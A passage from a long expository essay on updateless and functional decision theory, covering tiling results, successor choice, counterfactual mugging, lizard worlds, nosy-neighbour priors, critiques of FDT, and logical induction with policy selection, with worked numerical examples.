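Rewiring is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action on Monday. The third theorem adds that the robot only needs to know on Monday what rule it will use to decide which way to turn, not which way it will turn.

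Step 3 is the demanding one. "Argmax" means the option with the highest value, and the robot may not yet know which option that is. Suppose it now values turning left at 10 and turning right at 6, but suspects that, one time in five, its full calculation on Tuesday will misjudge the two and favour turning right. It then values "whatever my calculation rates highest" at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, and would gain 0.8 by rewiring itself to turn left. Faith in joint argmax rules this case out. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle.

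*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proposes to weaken the assumption. If the robot undervalues its later choice by at most ε, it follows directly from the original proof that the robot can prefer rewiring by at most ε. In the example, ε is 0.8. The paper also claims that the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, but this requires further conditions. In the main version, the probabilities of the agent's response to one observation must not depend on its response to another. Other versions replace this with a condition on which actions dominate, or require the agent to keep exploring its environment.

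All of these theorems measure value by the agent's own prior. They are about whether an updateless agent would want to change its procedure. An agent with badly mistaken beliefs could satisfy all of their assumptions.

### Choosing a successor

Fine-grained fairness, used in step 1, is open to a different objection. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a single game in which Alice and Bob each send an agent that can pay $1 to give the other side $10. Each agent can be either a "defect-bot", which never pays, or an updateless version of EDT, which rates each option by what choosing it is evidence for according to its sender's prior. Nobody can observe or predict what the other side does.

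Alice thinks that Bob is equally likely to send either kind of agent, and that two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike because they would reason alike. If she sends an updateless agent, it will pay, since paying is strong evidence that its counterpart, if there is one, will pay too. It values paying at about ½ × $10 − $1 = $4 and refusing at about $0.

But Alice's own choice is a different decision, and she believes that it tells her nothing about what Bob or his agent will do. Her payoffs are therefore roughly these:

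| Alice sends | Bob sends an updateless agent | Bob sends a defect-bot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| An updateless agent | $9 | −$1 | $4 |
| A defect-bot | $10 | $0 | $5 |

Alice sends the defect-bot. She follows ordinary EDT, but she has learned nothing yet, so she would make the same choice if she followed UDT 1.0 with the same beliefs. An updateless agent can therefore prefer a successor that is not updateless. Finnveden suspects that EDT would choose a successor that cooperates with the agents its maker was correlated with but ignores any new correlations of its own. He notes that sending an updateless agent would be much better than sending a defect-bot if each side could see what the other had sent.

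The example doesn't contradict the third theorem, because it breaks the assumption of fine-grained fairness. That assumption would require Alice to place the same value on forcing her agent to refuse as on letting it refuse by its own decision. She values the forced refusal at $5, but she values a free refusal at about nothing because it would be strong evidence that Bob's agent had also refused.

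Finnveden raised the problem with Demski, who replied that tiling arguments always depend on assumptions, so the useful question is under what conditions a theory tiles. One way to exclude the example is to assume that forcing an action in advance has the same correlations as choosing it later. Demski thought this was a big assumption but in the spirit of UDT, because the environment should respond to what an agent does, not to how it decides.

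Finnveden agreed that the assumption would probably be enough, but would not want to rely on it in practice. He compared a person who programs an early AI to take some action with the vastly more capable AI that decides on the same action a thousand years later. The person's choice probably correlates mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, while the AI's correlates mostly with those of other advanced AIs. Demski allowed that UDT may need to be generalized. He would count it a success if UDT at least chose a sensible successor when the assumption fails.

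### Mugging with a coin of unknown bias

Even an agent that doesn't want to change itself must decide how much its choices should depend on what it sees. Demski and colleagues examine this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased. Every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally likely at the start. The predictor first lets the agent watch some demonstration flips, then makes the flip that counts. The stakes here are again $100 and $1,000, ten times theirs.

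After k heads in n demonstration flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). So after ten heads in a row it is 11/12.

Suppose that after tails the predictor considers only whether the agent would have paid given the flips the agent actually saw. The agent should then treat each possible run of flips as a separate problem. If h is the probability of heads after the run, paying is worthwhile when 1,000(1 − h) exceeds 100h, or when h is below 10/11. An updateless agent therefore refuses after ten heads in ten flips, when h is 11/12, slightly above the threshold. After nine heads in nine flips, h is exactly 10/11 and the agent is indifferent.

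Now suppose that after tails the predictor awards the prize with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would have paid, summed over all the runs the agent might have seen. Demski and colleagues conclude that the agent should then always pay and that the evidence is irrelevant, as if the coin were known to be fair. Whether they are right depends on how the predictor weights the runs, which they do not specify.

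To check it, let P(e) be the prior probability of a run e, let h(e) be the probability of heads after it, and let w(e) be the weight it has in the predictor's total. By the prior, a policy of paying after e costs 100 × P(e) × h(e). Since the final flip has a prior probability of one half of landing tails, the policy gains 1,000 × ½ × w(e), provided that the weights do not depend on the coin's actual bias. If they do, the gain has to be averaged over the possible biases. Three natural choices of weights give different rules:

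| Weight given to each run of flips | Pay after the run if |
|---|---|
| Its prior probability, P(e) | h(e) is below 5, which is always true |
| Its probability given that the final flip is heads | the prize exceeds the payment |
| Its probability given the coin's actual bias | h(e) is below 10/11 |

The paper's remark that the evidence is irrelevant is exactly right for the weights in the middle row, because h(e) then appears in both the cost and the gain and cancels out. If the weights are the prior probabilities, perhaps the most natural reading of the paper's description, the advice to pay is right at these stakes, but the evidence can matter at others. If the prize were only $150, the agent should pay only when h(e) is below 0.75, although it should always pay if the coin is known to be fair. If the predictor uses the coin's actual bias, averaging over all the runs makes no difference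 and the 10/11 rule applies again.

The calculation supports the broader point that Demski and colleagues draw from the example, which is that an updateless agent responds to evidence when the predictor's own reasoning takes that evidence into account. They express the general condition by dividing expected utility among the possible observations:

E[u | φ] = Σ p(o | φ) · E[u | φ, o],

where φ is the fact that the agent would respond in a certain way to one particular observation. If φ barely affects the probabilities of the observations, or the expected utility after any of the others, then only one term of the sum depends on φ. The agent maximizes that term, which is what an updateful agent would do. UDT therefore behaves as if it had updated, unless its prior gives it a reason not to.

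### Lizard worlds

The prior may contain many such reasons, including very bad ones. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) begins with a predictor that returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid $10,000 every week to an agent that would have kept handing over the money. UDT still uses the prior probability of one half for each side, so a UDT agent pays every week forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth payment. Dai saw nothing wrong with continuing to pay, and Demski later conceded that the example persuades only people who already share his doubts.

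He thinks a second example is more convincing. An agent's prior gives it an even chance of finding itself on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they greatly reward any agent whose policy is the one an updateful theory would recommend if it ignored their offer. The agent finds itself on Earth and meets the counterfactual mugger. If the lizards' reward is large enough, an agent following UDT refuses to pay.

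The agent knows it is on Earth, but it refuses to pay because a policy of paying on Earth would have lost it the reward in Lizard World, and its prior still gives that world a probability of one half. No observation can change this, because the agent always rates its policies using the same prior.

Lizard World can make refusing the better choice even if its prior probability is small. If that probability is q and the reward is worth L dollars, refusing a single mugging is better when qL exceeds (1 − q) × 450. If q is one in a million, a reward of about $450 million is enough. A cap on the utility of any outcome would limit such bribes but would not remove them all.

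Detailed knowledge can make the agent more vulnerable. Suppose that it has made 20 observations, each of which had a probability of one half. Its exact history had a prior probability of about one in a million, so by the prior a gain of $100 in its actual situation is worth about a hundredth of a cent. Suppose also that, on a hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million, someone elsewhere pays $1,000 depending on what the agent would do after exactly that history. That payment is worth about a tenth of a cent, so it outweighs the $100 gain. An updateful agent would by now assign its actual situation a probability of nearly one.

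These cases matter for the argument in favour of UDT because the usual claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assumes that no such hypothesis interferes. That is easy to assume when the probabilities are given as part of the problem, but a real agent has to learn what kind of world it is in, so it needs a prior that gives some probability to a vast range of possibilities. Solomonoff's prior, a standard example, gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. Many of those hypotheses describe strange worlds that reward strange policies.

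One reader replied that these worlds might cancel out, since for every world that rewards some behaviour there may be another that punishes it. Demski accepted that he had overstated the problem when he wrote that UDT with a broad prior would probably not learn, but he still doubted that everything would cancel. He now claimed that, unless someone designs the prior to avoid the problem, an agent will probably face many situations where imaginary alternatives influence it more than its knowledge of its actual circumstances does.

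### Nosy neighbours

The same problem can arise without lizards or predictors, if an agent also cares about what happens in worlds other than its own. Demski returned to it in *Geometric UDT* (2025), with an example about an AI system that has to learn what people value. Its designers know that people value either puppies or rainbows, and think the two equally likely. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The wrong product is worth nothing. The system can observe which kind of world it is in within seconds of being switched on.

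An updateless system handles this version correctly. Always making rainbows has an expected value of 50, and always making puppies 45. Making whatever people in the actual world value has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, so the best policy under the prior is to observe what they value and make that.

Now suppose that the value of a policy also depends on what the system would have made in the other world. If people value rainbows, rainbows made in puppy-world count as much as those made in their own world, and the same goes for puppies if people value puppies. Demski calls hypotheses of this kind "nosy neighbours", a name he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor.

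| Policy | Value if only the actual world counts | Value if both worlds count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people in each world value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

The best policy is now to always make rainbows. If people turn out to value puppies, the system will observe this and still fill the universe with rainbows.

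This can happen even if the two worlds do not count equally. If products in the other world count for a fraction n of what they would at home, always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50n, while matching each world is still worth 95. Always making rainbows is therefore better when n is above 0.9. This threshold falls as the prizes become more unequal. If a universe of puppies were worth only 50, matching would be worth 75, and always making rainbows would be better whenever n was above 0.5.

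Things in one world can depend on what happens in another, odd as that may seem, because a world can contain good evidence about what would have happened elsewhere. Someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, for example, and mathematics arguably includes a description of both. *Geometric UDT* gives the example of caring about what happens in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system in which patterns evolve on a grid, whether or not anyone runs it on a computer. Beliefs alone can have a similar effect, if the agent thinks that a powerful being in puppy-world creates or destroys puppies according to what the system would have done in rainbow-world.

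One reader replied that always making rainbows is the right answer under these assumptions. If the value of an outcome under each hypothesis does not depend on which world is actual, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed, provided that people really want an even mixture of the two. But if people have definite values and merely do not know what they are, he regarded the policy as an avoidable catastrophe when those values favor puppies.

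His reply depends on caring about something other than expected value under the prior. Always making rainbows yields 200 if people value rainbows and 0 if they value puppies, while matching yields 100 or 90. No policy is best in both cases, so a designer who prefers matching gives up a little expected value to guarantee that the system will not completely ignore people's true values.

### Whether the fault lies in the prior

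Dai did not think lizard worlds showed a special weakness in UDT, since an updateful agent can also have a foolish prior. It might start with a high probability that a God who never otherwise intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Dai asked why a reasonable prior would not solve both problems by giving such hypotheses very low probabilities. He was also unsure that priors are merely subjective, and saw deciding what they should contain as part of general philosophical work, with little to do with learning.

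Demski accepted the comparison but thought UDT was considerably worse off, because updateful agents have ways of dealing with imaginary heavens that don't help an updateless agent deal with lizards. The two cases clearly differ in at least one way. The God who rewards abstinence is compatible with everything the apple-avoider sees, so its evidence gives it no reason to drop the idea. The agent on Earth has conclusive evidence that it is not in Lizard World, but the lizards still control its behaviour.

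A designer could follow Dai's suggestion by giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero. *Geometric UDT* rejects this because human values may well be nosy. Someone who opposes torture may oppose it even in a world where people have come to approve of it, and a prior that excluded such preferences would leave out something people care about.

Defenders of UDT can still say that it departs from updateful behaviour only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason that is good according to the prior is not necessarily good. It is good in a textbook problem, where the author stipulates that the coin is fair and that no lizards are watching. Outside such problems, Demski thinks it is hard to remove the nonsense from a broad prior without learning which parts are nonsense, so he would let the agent revise the prior itself. If Dai is right, careful thought about priors could remove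 the nonsense before the agent acts on one.

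## What functional decision theory leaves open

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the best-known attempt to get the benefits of commitment without making any commitments. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, because others may have modelled that procedure. A CDT agent instead asks which physical act would lead to the best outcome.

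### The formula and its inputs

FDT chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

Here V is the utility of the outcome, and the agent needs three inputs:

- P is the agent's probabilities. They cover mathematical facts as well as physical ones, including the output of FDT itself.
- G is a graph of what depends on what. Arrows lead from a computation to the things that would be different if its output were different.
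- x is the observation, such as "the coin landed heads".

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To rate an action, the agent sets the output of its own procedure to that action, recalculates everything downstream in G, and leaves the rest unchanged. The FDT(P, G, x) inside the formula is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the answer the agent is about to compute, so the agent doesn't need to know that answer in advance.

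Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation that G records. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, even though neither affects the other. If both are also pink, that is only a coincidence, because one would still be pink if the owner of the other had bought a green one. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence.

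In the same notation, CDT maximizes

E[V | do(act = a), observation = x].

A CDT agent conditions on what it has seen, but the FDT formula uses the observation only to determine which output the agent is choosing. After seeing heads, an FDT agent chooses its response to heads, but it rates that response with the same probability distribution P it would have used after seeing tails.

One line in the paper seems to contradict this. It concerns a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Box A holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take B alone on seeing it full, and has otherwise left B empty. The agent sees that B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares print an expectation conditioned on that sight, but they leave the condition out of their arithmetic. If the agent would take both boxes whenever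 B is empty, their method gives

- B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Both sums include cases where B is empty. An agent that conditioned on seeing B full would rule those cases out. It would then value B alone at $1,000,000 and both boxes at $1,001,000, so it would take both.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, as UDT 1.1 does. They use the simpler formula because the difference doesn't matter in their examples.

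### What FDT settles

Given P and G, FDT handles several problems that divide the older theories:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with box B closed | Takes both boxes | Takes B alone | Takes B alone |
| Newcomb's problem with B open and full | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Takes B alone |
| Smoking when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer | Smokes | Refrains | Smokes |
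| The termite letter | Refuses to pay | Pays | Refuses to pay |

In the last problem, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter only if she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or has termites and won't pay. Under EDT she pays, because once the letter arrives, paying is proof that she has no termites. Under FDT she refuses, because her response affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is p, a policy of paying costs her $1,000 × (1 − p) on average and gains her nothing.

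FDT also lets an agent commit to refusing blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer can do $1,000,000 of damage, demands $1,000, and makes the threat only if he predicts that the agent will pay. If he wrongly predicts payment with probability e, a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. The agent therefore refuses whenever e is below 0.1 percent, even when it is holding the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it.

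The same rule produces all these answers, and the agent never has to sign a contract or avoid information.

### Which probabilities the agent uses

The FDT formula specifies how to choose once P is given, but not where P comes from or when the agent may replace it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an agent's model of the world could be a probability distribution "updated on her observations thus far", a collection of beliefs and intuitions, or something else. In their worked examples, they stipulate a P and a G that fit the situation.

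The choice of P matters in counterfactual mugging. Suppose the coin has landed heads and the predictor is asking for $100:

| Probabilities used as P | Chance of heads | Value of paying | Value of refusing | FDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those held before seeing the coin | ½ | $450 | $0 | Pay |
| Those held after seeing the coin | 1 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

The formula, the observation and the predictor's link to the agent's procedure are the same in both rows. But the agent only earns money through that link after tails, and in the second row tails has probability zero.

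Yudkowsky and Soares clearly intend the first row, since they say that FDT agents act as they would have precommitted to act. Yet their agents have evidently updated P on some evidence. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent trusts the predictor because 99 percent of its similar past predictions were correct. The agent must have learned this track record at some point, and P already reflects it, but P doesn't reflect the sight of the full box, which is also evidence.

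The only difference is that the agent learned of the track record before the problem began. Whoever writes a textbook problem decides where it begins, but no one decides this for an agent that learns continuously. In Nesov's version of the mugging, the agent never knew the rules before it learned the result.

One solution is to count everything the agent ever learns as part of x and keep the P it started with. Demski favours a reading like this. In a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he described FDT as an umbrella term, vague partly by design, and UDT as the more concrete theory. Judging every choice by the original prior, as UDT does, makes the theory definite but exposes the agent to lizard worlds and nosy neighbours.

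Alternatively, the agent could update P from time to time, perhaps whenever it finishes a problem. It would then need a rule for when to update. FDT doesn't provide one, and Soto's dilemma applies to any such rule.

### Committing before thinking

In Chicken, the chance that a rival will yield is also part of the input. An FDT agent that is 95 percent sure its rival will yield commits to daring, as in the earlier example. Committing is worth 0.45 by the agent's current P, while thinking first is worth −1 if the rival commits in the meantime.

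The agent applies FDT correctly. Further thought might have lowered its confidence enough to change its choice, but the formula doesn't require it to do that thinking before it settles on P. This is how FDT agents can end up in a commitment race.

The graph G can prevent the race if the agent recognizes that its rival may be reasoning in the same way. Let r be the probability that the rival's procedure will give the same output as the agent's. If both commit, each gets −10. If both think first, suppose they coordinate, swerve and get 0. If their procedures are unrelated, the values are 0.45 and −1 as before. Then

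- committing is worth 0.45(1 − r) − 10r
- thinking first is worth −(1 − r).

Thinking first is better when r is above about 0.13, so even a weak link between the two procedures can stop an FDT agent from racing, whereas a CDT agent would ignore the link. But the FDT agent needs some way to determine r.

### Which computations depend on which

Yudkowsky and Soares write that inferring subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment is "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Pearl gave an account of how to infer causal structure from data, but nobody has given an accepted equivalent for dependence between computations. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), a version of the theory published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, also relies on subjunctive dependence.

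The output of a procedure on a given input is a mathematical fact, so if FDT in fact outputs "pay", an agent considering refusing has to suppose something mathematically false. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that there are no good models of how to do this. Schwarz, a philosopher, refereed the 2017 paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. He published his criticisms after the editors rejected the paper.

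In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. So if FDT takes one box, supposing that it takes both would imply that box B is empty and also that it contains a million dollars. Schwarz also asks whether an agent that imagines FDT giving a different answer to this problem should imagine its answers to other problems changing too. If so, the agent might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

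He suggests that the agent could instead suppose it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain way, which is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general worry by pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. An FDT agent also only needs to work out how others' predictions of its action would differ if its procedure gave another output, which people seem to do quite well without a theory.

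MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. The two calculators compute the same function if a minus sign means "positive" in that country but not if it means "negative", and nothing inside the machines determines which it means.

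He points out that many predictors don't model an agent's procedure. One might predict that an agent will take one box because she is Scottish, and Scots tend to. On the most natural reading, FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes, as CDT does, even though the argument for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski replied that it isn't obvious that an agent should take one box against such a crude predictor. He agreed that the general problem is serious, but he thought CDT faces it too, because physics is itself mathematical and a claim about what an act would cause is ultimately a claim about mathematics. He also suggested that these dependencies might be subjective, as Bayesians take probabilities to be.

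Soto goes further, claiming in an essay from his series *Counterfactuals and Updatelessness* that evidential correlations are subjective, so how much one computation's output reveals about another's depends on who is observing them. For example, suppose two programs use different methods to find out whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. Observers can disagree about how closely the outputs are linked without any of them being mistaken. Someone who knows what the programs do will treat their outputs as perfectly linked, someone who can't read the code may see no connection, and someone who already knows the digit learns nothing about one program by running the other.

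Soto's claim is about evidence, so a defender of FDT could still hope for an objective account of subjunctive dependence. Without one, the agent's graph will change as the agent learns, so FDT needs a rule for revising G as well as P. Two FDT agents may also disagree about how closely they are linked. If one puts r at 0.2 and the other at 0.05 in the game of Chicken above, the first thinks while the second commits. When the first learns of the commitment, it faces a rival who will not swerve, and it gets −1 if it swerves.

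### Bomb

MacAskill devised a case in which FDT requires an agent to act against evidence in plain view. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict which box you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she left that box empty. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

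Under FDT you take Left. Suppose you consider dying as bad as losing $10 million. A policy of taking Left kills you only when the predictor is wrong, so its expected cost, by the probabilities you held beforehand, is 10⁷ × 10⁻²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. Taking Right costs $100. You would switch to Right only if you considered burning to death worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. If FDT's formula conditioned on the bomb, as CDT's does, Left would cost $10 million and Right $100.

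MacAskill argues that taking Left in Bomb, as FDT recommends, violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each action should take the action with the highest payoff. CDT and EDT both satisfy the principle in Bomb by taking Right.

Demski answered that the case should be judged by the chances that existed before the prediction. An agent who takes Left almost certainly sees no bomb and saves $100. On his view, objecting that a rare agent does see one is like calling a bet at excellent odds irrational because it lost. One weakness of the analogy is that a gambler can't take back a bet after the dice have fallen, while the person in front of the boxes can still take Right.

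The answer also depends on what the predictor simulated. One reader pointed out that if the simulated agent saw no bomb, an updateless agent can take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't, and the dispute disappears. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) rules out this case by specifying that the predictor predicted what you would do on seeing the bomb.

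Another reader thought it more probable that you had been misinformed about the predictor. That possibility makes the problem of fixed probabilities worse. Suppose you began with a one-in-a-million suspicion that the bomb would be in Left whatever you were going to choose. By your original P, a policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of about $10, which is still less than $100. But if you are the kind of agent who takes Left and you see the bomb there, the odds are about 10¹⁸ to 1 that your suspicion was right, rather than that a reliable predictor made a mistake. You have overwhelming evidence that you were wrong to trust the predictor, but if P stays fixed, you take Left anyway.

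MacAskill also raised a more everyday objection. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you then tasted both and preferred hummus. He thought maximizing expected utility under the prior would make you choose avocado. Demski replied that the best policy under the prior is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to like. Demski is right, for the same reason that an updateless walker heeds the weather forecast. Bomb is different because the prediction depends on how you would respond to the bomb.

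### Judging acts or policies

Schwarz makes his objection with smaller stakes. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal something you have done, which would ruin you, unless you pay $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. Under FDT you refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

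Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents get more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among agents who are being blackmailed, those who pay do better, but FDT agents do better on average if the comparison includes all the times that nobody tried to blackmail them. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count those times, but he thinks we should test a decision theory by how well it does in each problem, however the problem arose. He would also build an agent that follows CDT rather than FDT, but has enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in, or cares enough about others to cooperate with them.

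Schwarz's example Procreation is meant to show that FDT agents can do worse even by a broader measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably never have been born. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he is miserable, although he already knows that he exists. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and has a better life. One reader replied that an FDT agent who stayed childless would probably never have existed to enjoy it. Schwarz answered that, if the father's choice is only probably the same, he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better.

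MacAskill would judge acts and dispositions separately. It may be best to be someone who refuses blackmail, and refusing may still be the wrong act once the threat has arrived. Demski thinks the main argument for FDT holds despite this distinction. If agents following CDT or EDT could choose a procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT over their own, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. He therefore thinks the best act is the one that belongs to the best policy.

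That reply still leaves open which probabilities should determine the best policy. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is superior in problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour, so the claim doesn't cover an agent whose P is mistaken. They also say anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. MacAskill replies that it depends on what the parent knows. A parent who doesn't know how the coin landed in counterfactual mugging should hope that his daughter would pay after heads, since this is worth $450 to her on average, but a parent who knows it landed heads should hope she refuses.

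## Updateless choice for agents still working out the mathematics

Judging policies by a prior is most attractive when the prior is sensible. The examples so far have used a probability of one half, both for a fair coin and for a digit of pi that nobody has computed. An agent that has just begun to think may not have such reasonable probabilities. It hasn't worked out what follows from its own assumptions, and its first guesses about mathematics may be wildly wrong or contradict each other. If it keeps choosing by those guesses, it will keep commitments that it made before it understood them.

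Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. The dominant theories of rational choice assume that an agent can perform every relevant computation, as *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how demanding this is with a digit of pi. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, because any statement implies every mathematical truth. A claim can't be less probable than something that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit, without having calculated anything.

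### Prices on mathematical claims

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them over time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a market with four parts:

1. **Prices.** On each day n, the reasoner gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of one half.
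2. **A deductive process.** A slow source of proofs adds to a list of established theorems each day.
3. **Traders.** A trader is a program that reads the prices up to and including today's and places orders to buy and sell. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.
4. **Exploitation.** Each day, the trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of true and false that the theorems so far leave open. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit.

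The market is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n.

For example, take an endless series of digits of pi, each so far out that no efficient trader can calculate it before the deductive process does. Suppose the reasoner always prices the claim that the digit is a 7 at 50 cents. A trader can sell one share in each claim. About nine times in ten, the digit is not a 7 and the trader keeps the 50 cents. Otherwise it pays out $1 and loses 50 cents. It gains 40 cents per share on average, and it can limit its risk by waiting for old bets to pay off before making many new ones. Its profit has no limit, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor. A logical inductor's price for such claims has to approach 10 cents.

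Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion, though it is far too slow to use. For any trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. If a trader buys below 30 cents, sells above it, and shrinks its orders smoothly to zero as the price approaches 30 cents, the algorithm can set the price there. As the days pass, the algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and looks for prices that leave the supertrader with almost nothing to gain. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* describes the result as a simulated prediction market in which every possible polynomial-time trader takes part.

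A logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones. But these guarantees concern the long run, because a trader must make unlimited profits to exploit the market, and no finite number of bad prices allows that. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days, so its prices for the first million days could be anything.

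This is awkward for UDT, which judges every choice by the agent's earliest beliefs. Demski and colleagues call the prior of such an agent "terrible" and its judgments basically arbitrary.

Acting on the latest prices avoids this, but an agent that does so refuses to pay in the counterlogical mugging once it has computed the digit, so it would want to modify itself beforehand. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a further difficulty. When the agent is offered a choice between $5 and $10, it may begin with a rich trader that bets heavily that taking the $10 would turn out badly. That bet is settled only if the agent takes the $10. The agent never does, so the trader keeps its money and the agent takes $5 every time.

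### Letting an early stage choose the policy

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed dividing the decision between two stages of the same logical inductor. On the nth problem it faces, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor to day f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. Demski suggests the logarithm of n.
2. It uses those early prices to choose a policy. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later prices and returns an action.
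3. It runs the inductor to day n.
4. It gives the later prices to the policy and takes the action that comes out.

Occasionally the agent picks a policy at random instead, to find out what happens under policies it would otherwise never try, and this is how it learns to take the $10.

If f(n) is the logarithm to base 2, then on problem one million the early stage runs to about day 20 and the later stage to day one million. The early stage may have no useful beliefs about that problem, because sentences containing such large numbers are not yet on the market. It therefore estimates how well each policy would do on an unspecified problem of the same kind.

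In the counterlogical mugging, let q be the early stage's price for "the digit is even". A policy of paying is worth 1,000(1 − q) − 100q dollars, so it is better than refusing when q is below 10/11. The outcome depends on how much the early stage has worked out:

| What the early stage knows | Price q | Value of paying | Policy it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing, so the price is arbitrary | 0.95, say | −$45 | Refuse |
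| Digits like this are even about half the time | 0.5 | $450 | Pay |
| The digit is even | 1 | −$100 | Refuse |

In the middle row, the agent pays even though its later stage has computed the digit. Demski argues that the agent will settle on paying as long as its early stage isn't powerful enough to compute the digit.

Policy selection also handles a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent can think for longer than the predictor. Suppose the predictor runs to day 1,000 and the agent to day one million. An agent that updates can repeat the predictor's calculation and find out whether box B is full. Either way, taking both boxes gets it an extra $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor learns that the agent always does this, so it leaves B empty and the agent gets $1,000. An EDT agent too slow to simulate the predictor would have taken B alone and received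 $1,000,000.

With policy selection, the predictor has time to run the agent's early stage, which stops at day 20, and see which policy it chooses. The early stage doesn't yet know what is in B, but it can tell that the contents depend on the policy, so it chooses to take B alone and the agent gets $1,000,000. If the early stage ran to day 10,000 instead, it would run for longer than the predictor could, learn what was in the box and choose to take both.

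The best policy depends on the predictor's rule for filling B. If the predictor fills B whenever it is at least 95 percent confident that the agent will take B alone, the agent can take B alone slightly more than 95 percent of the time and average almost $50 more than if it always did. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence p, the agent expects 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars and should always take B alone.

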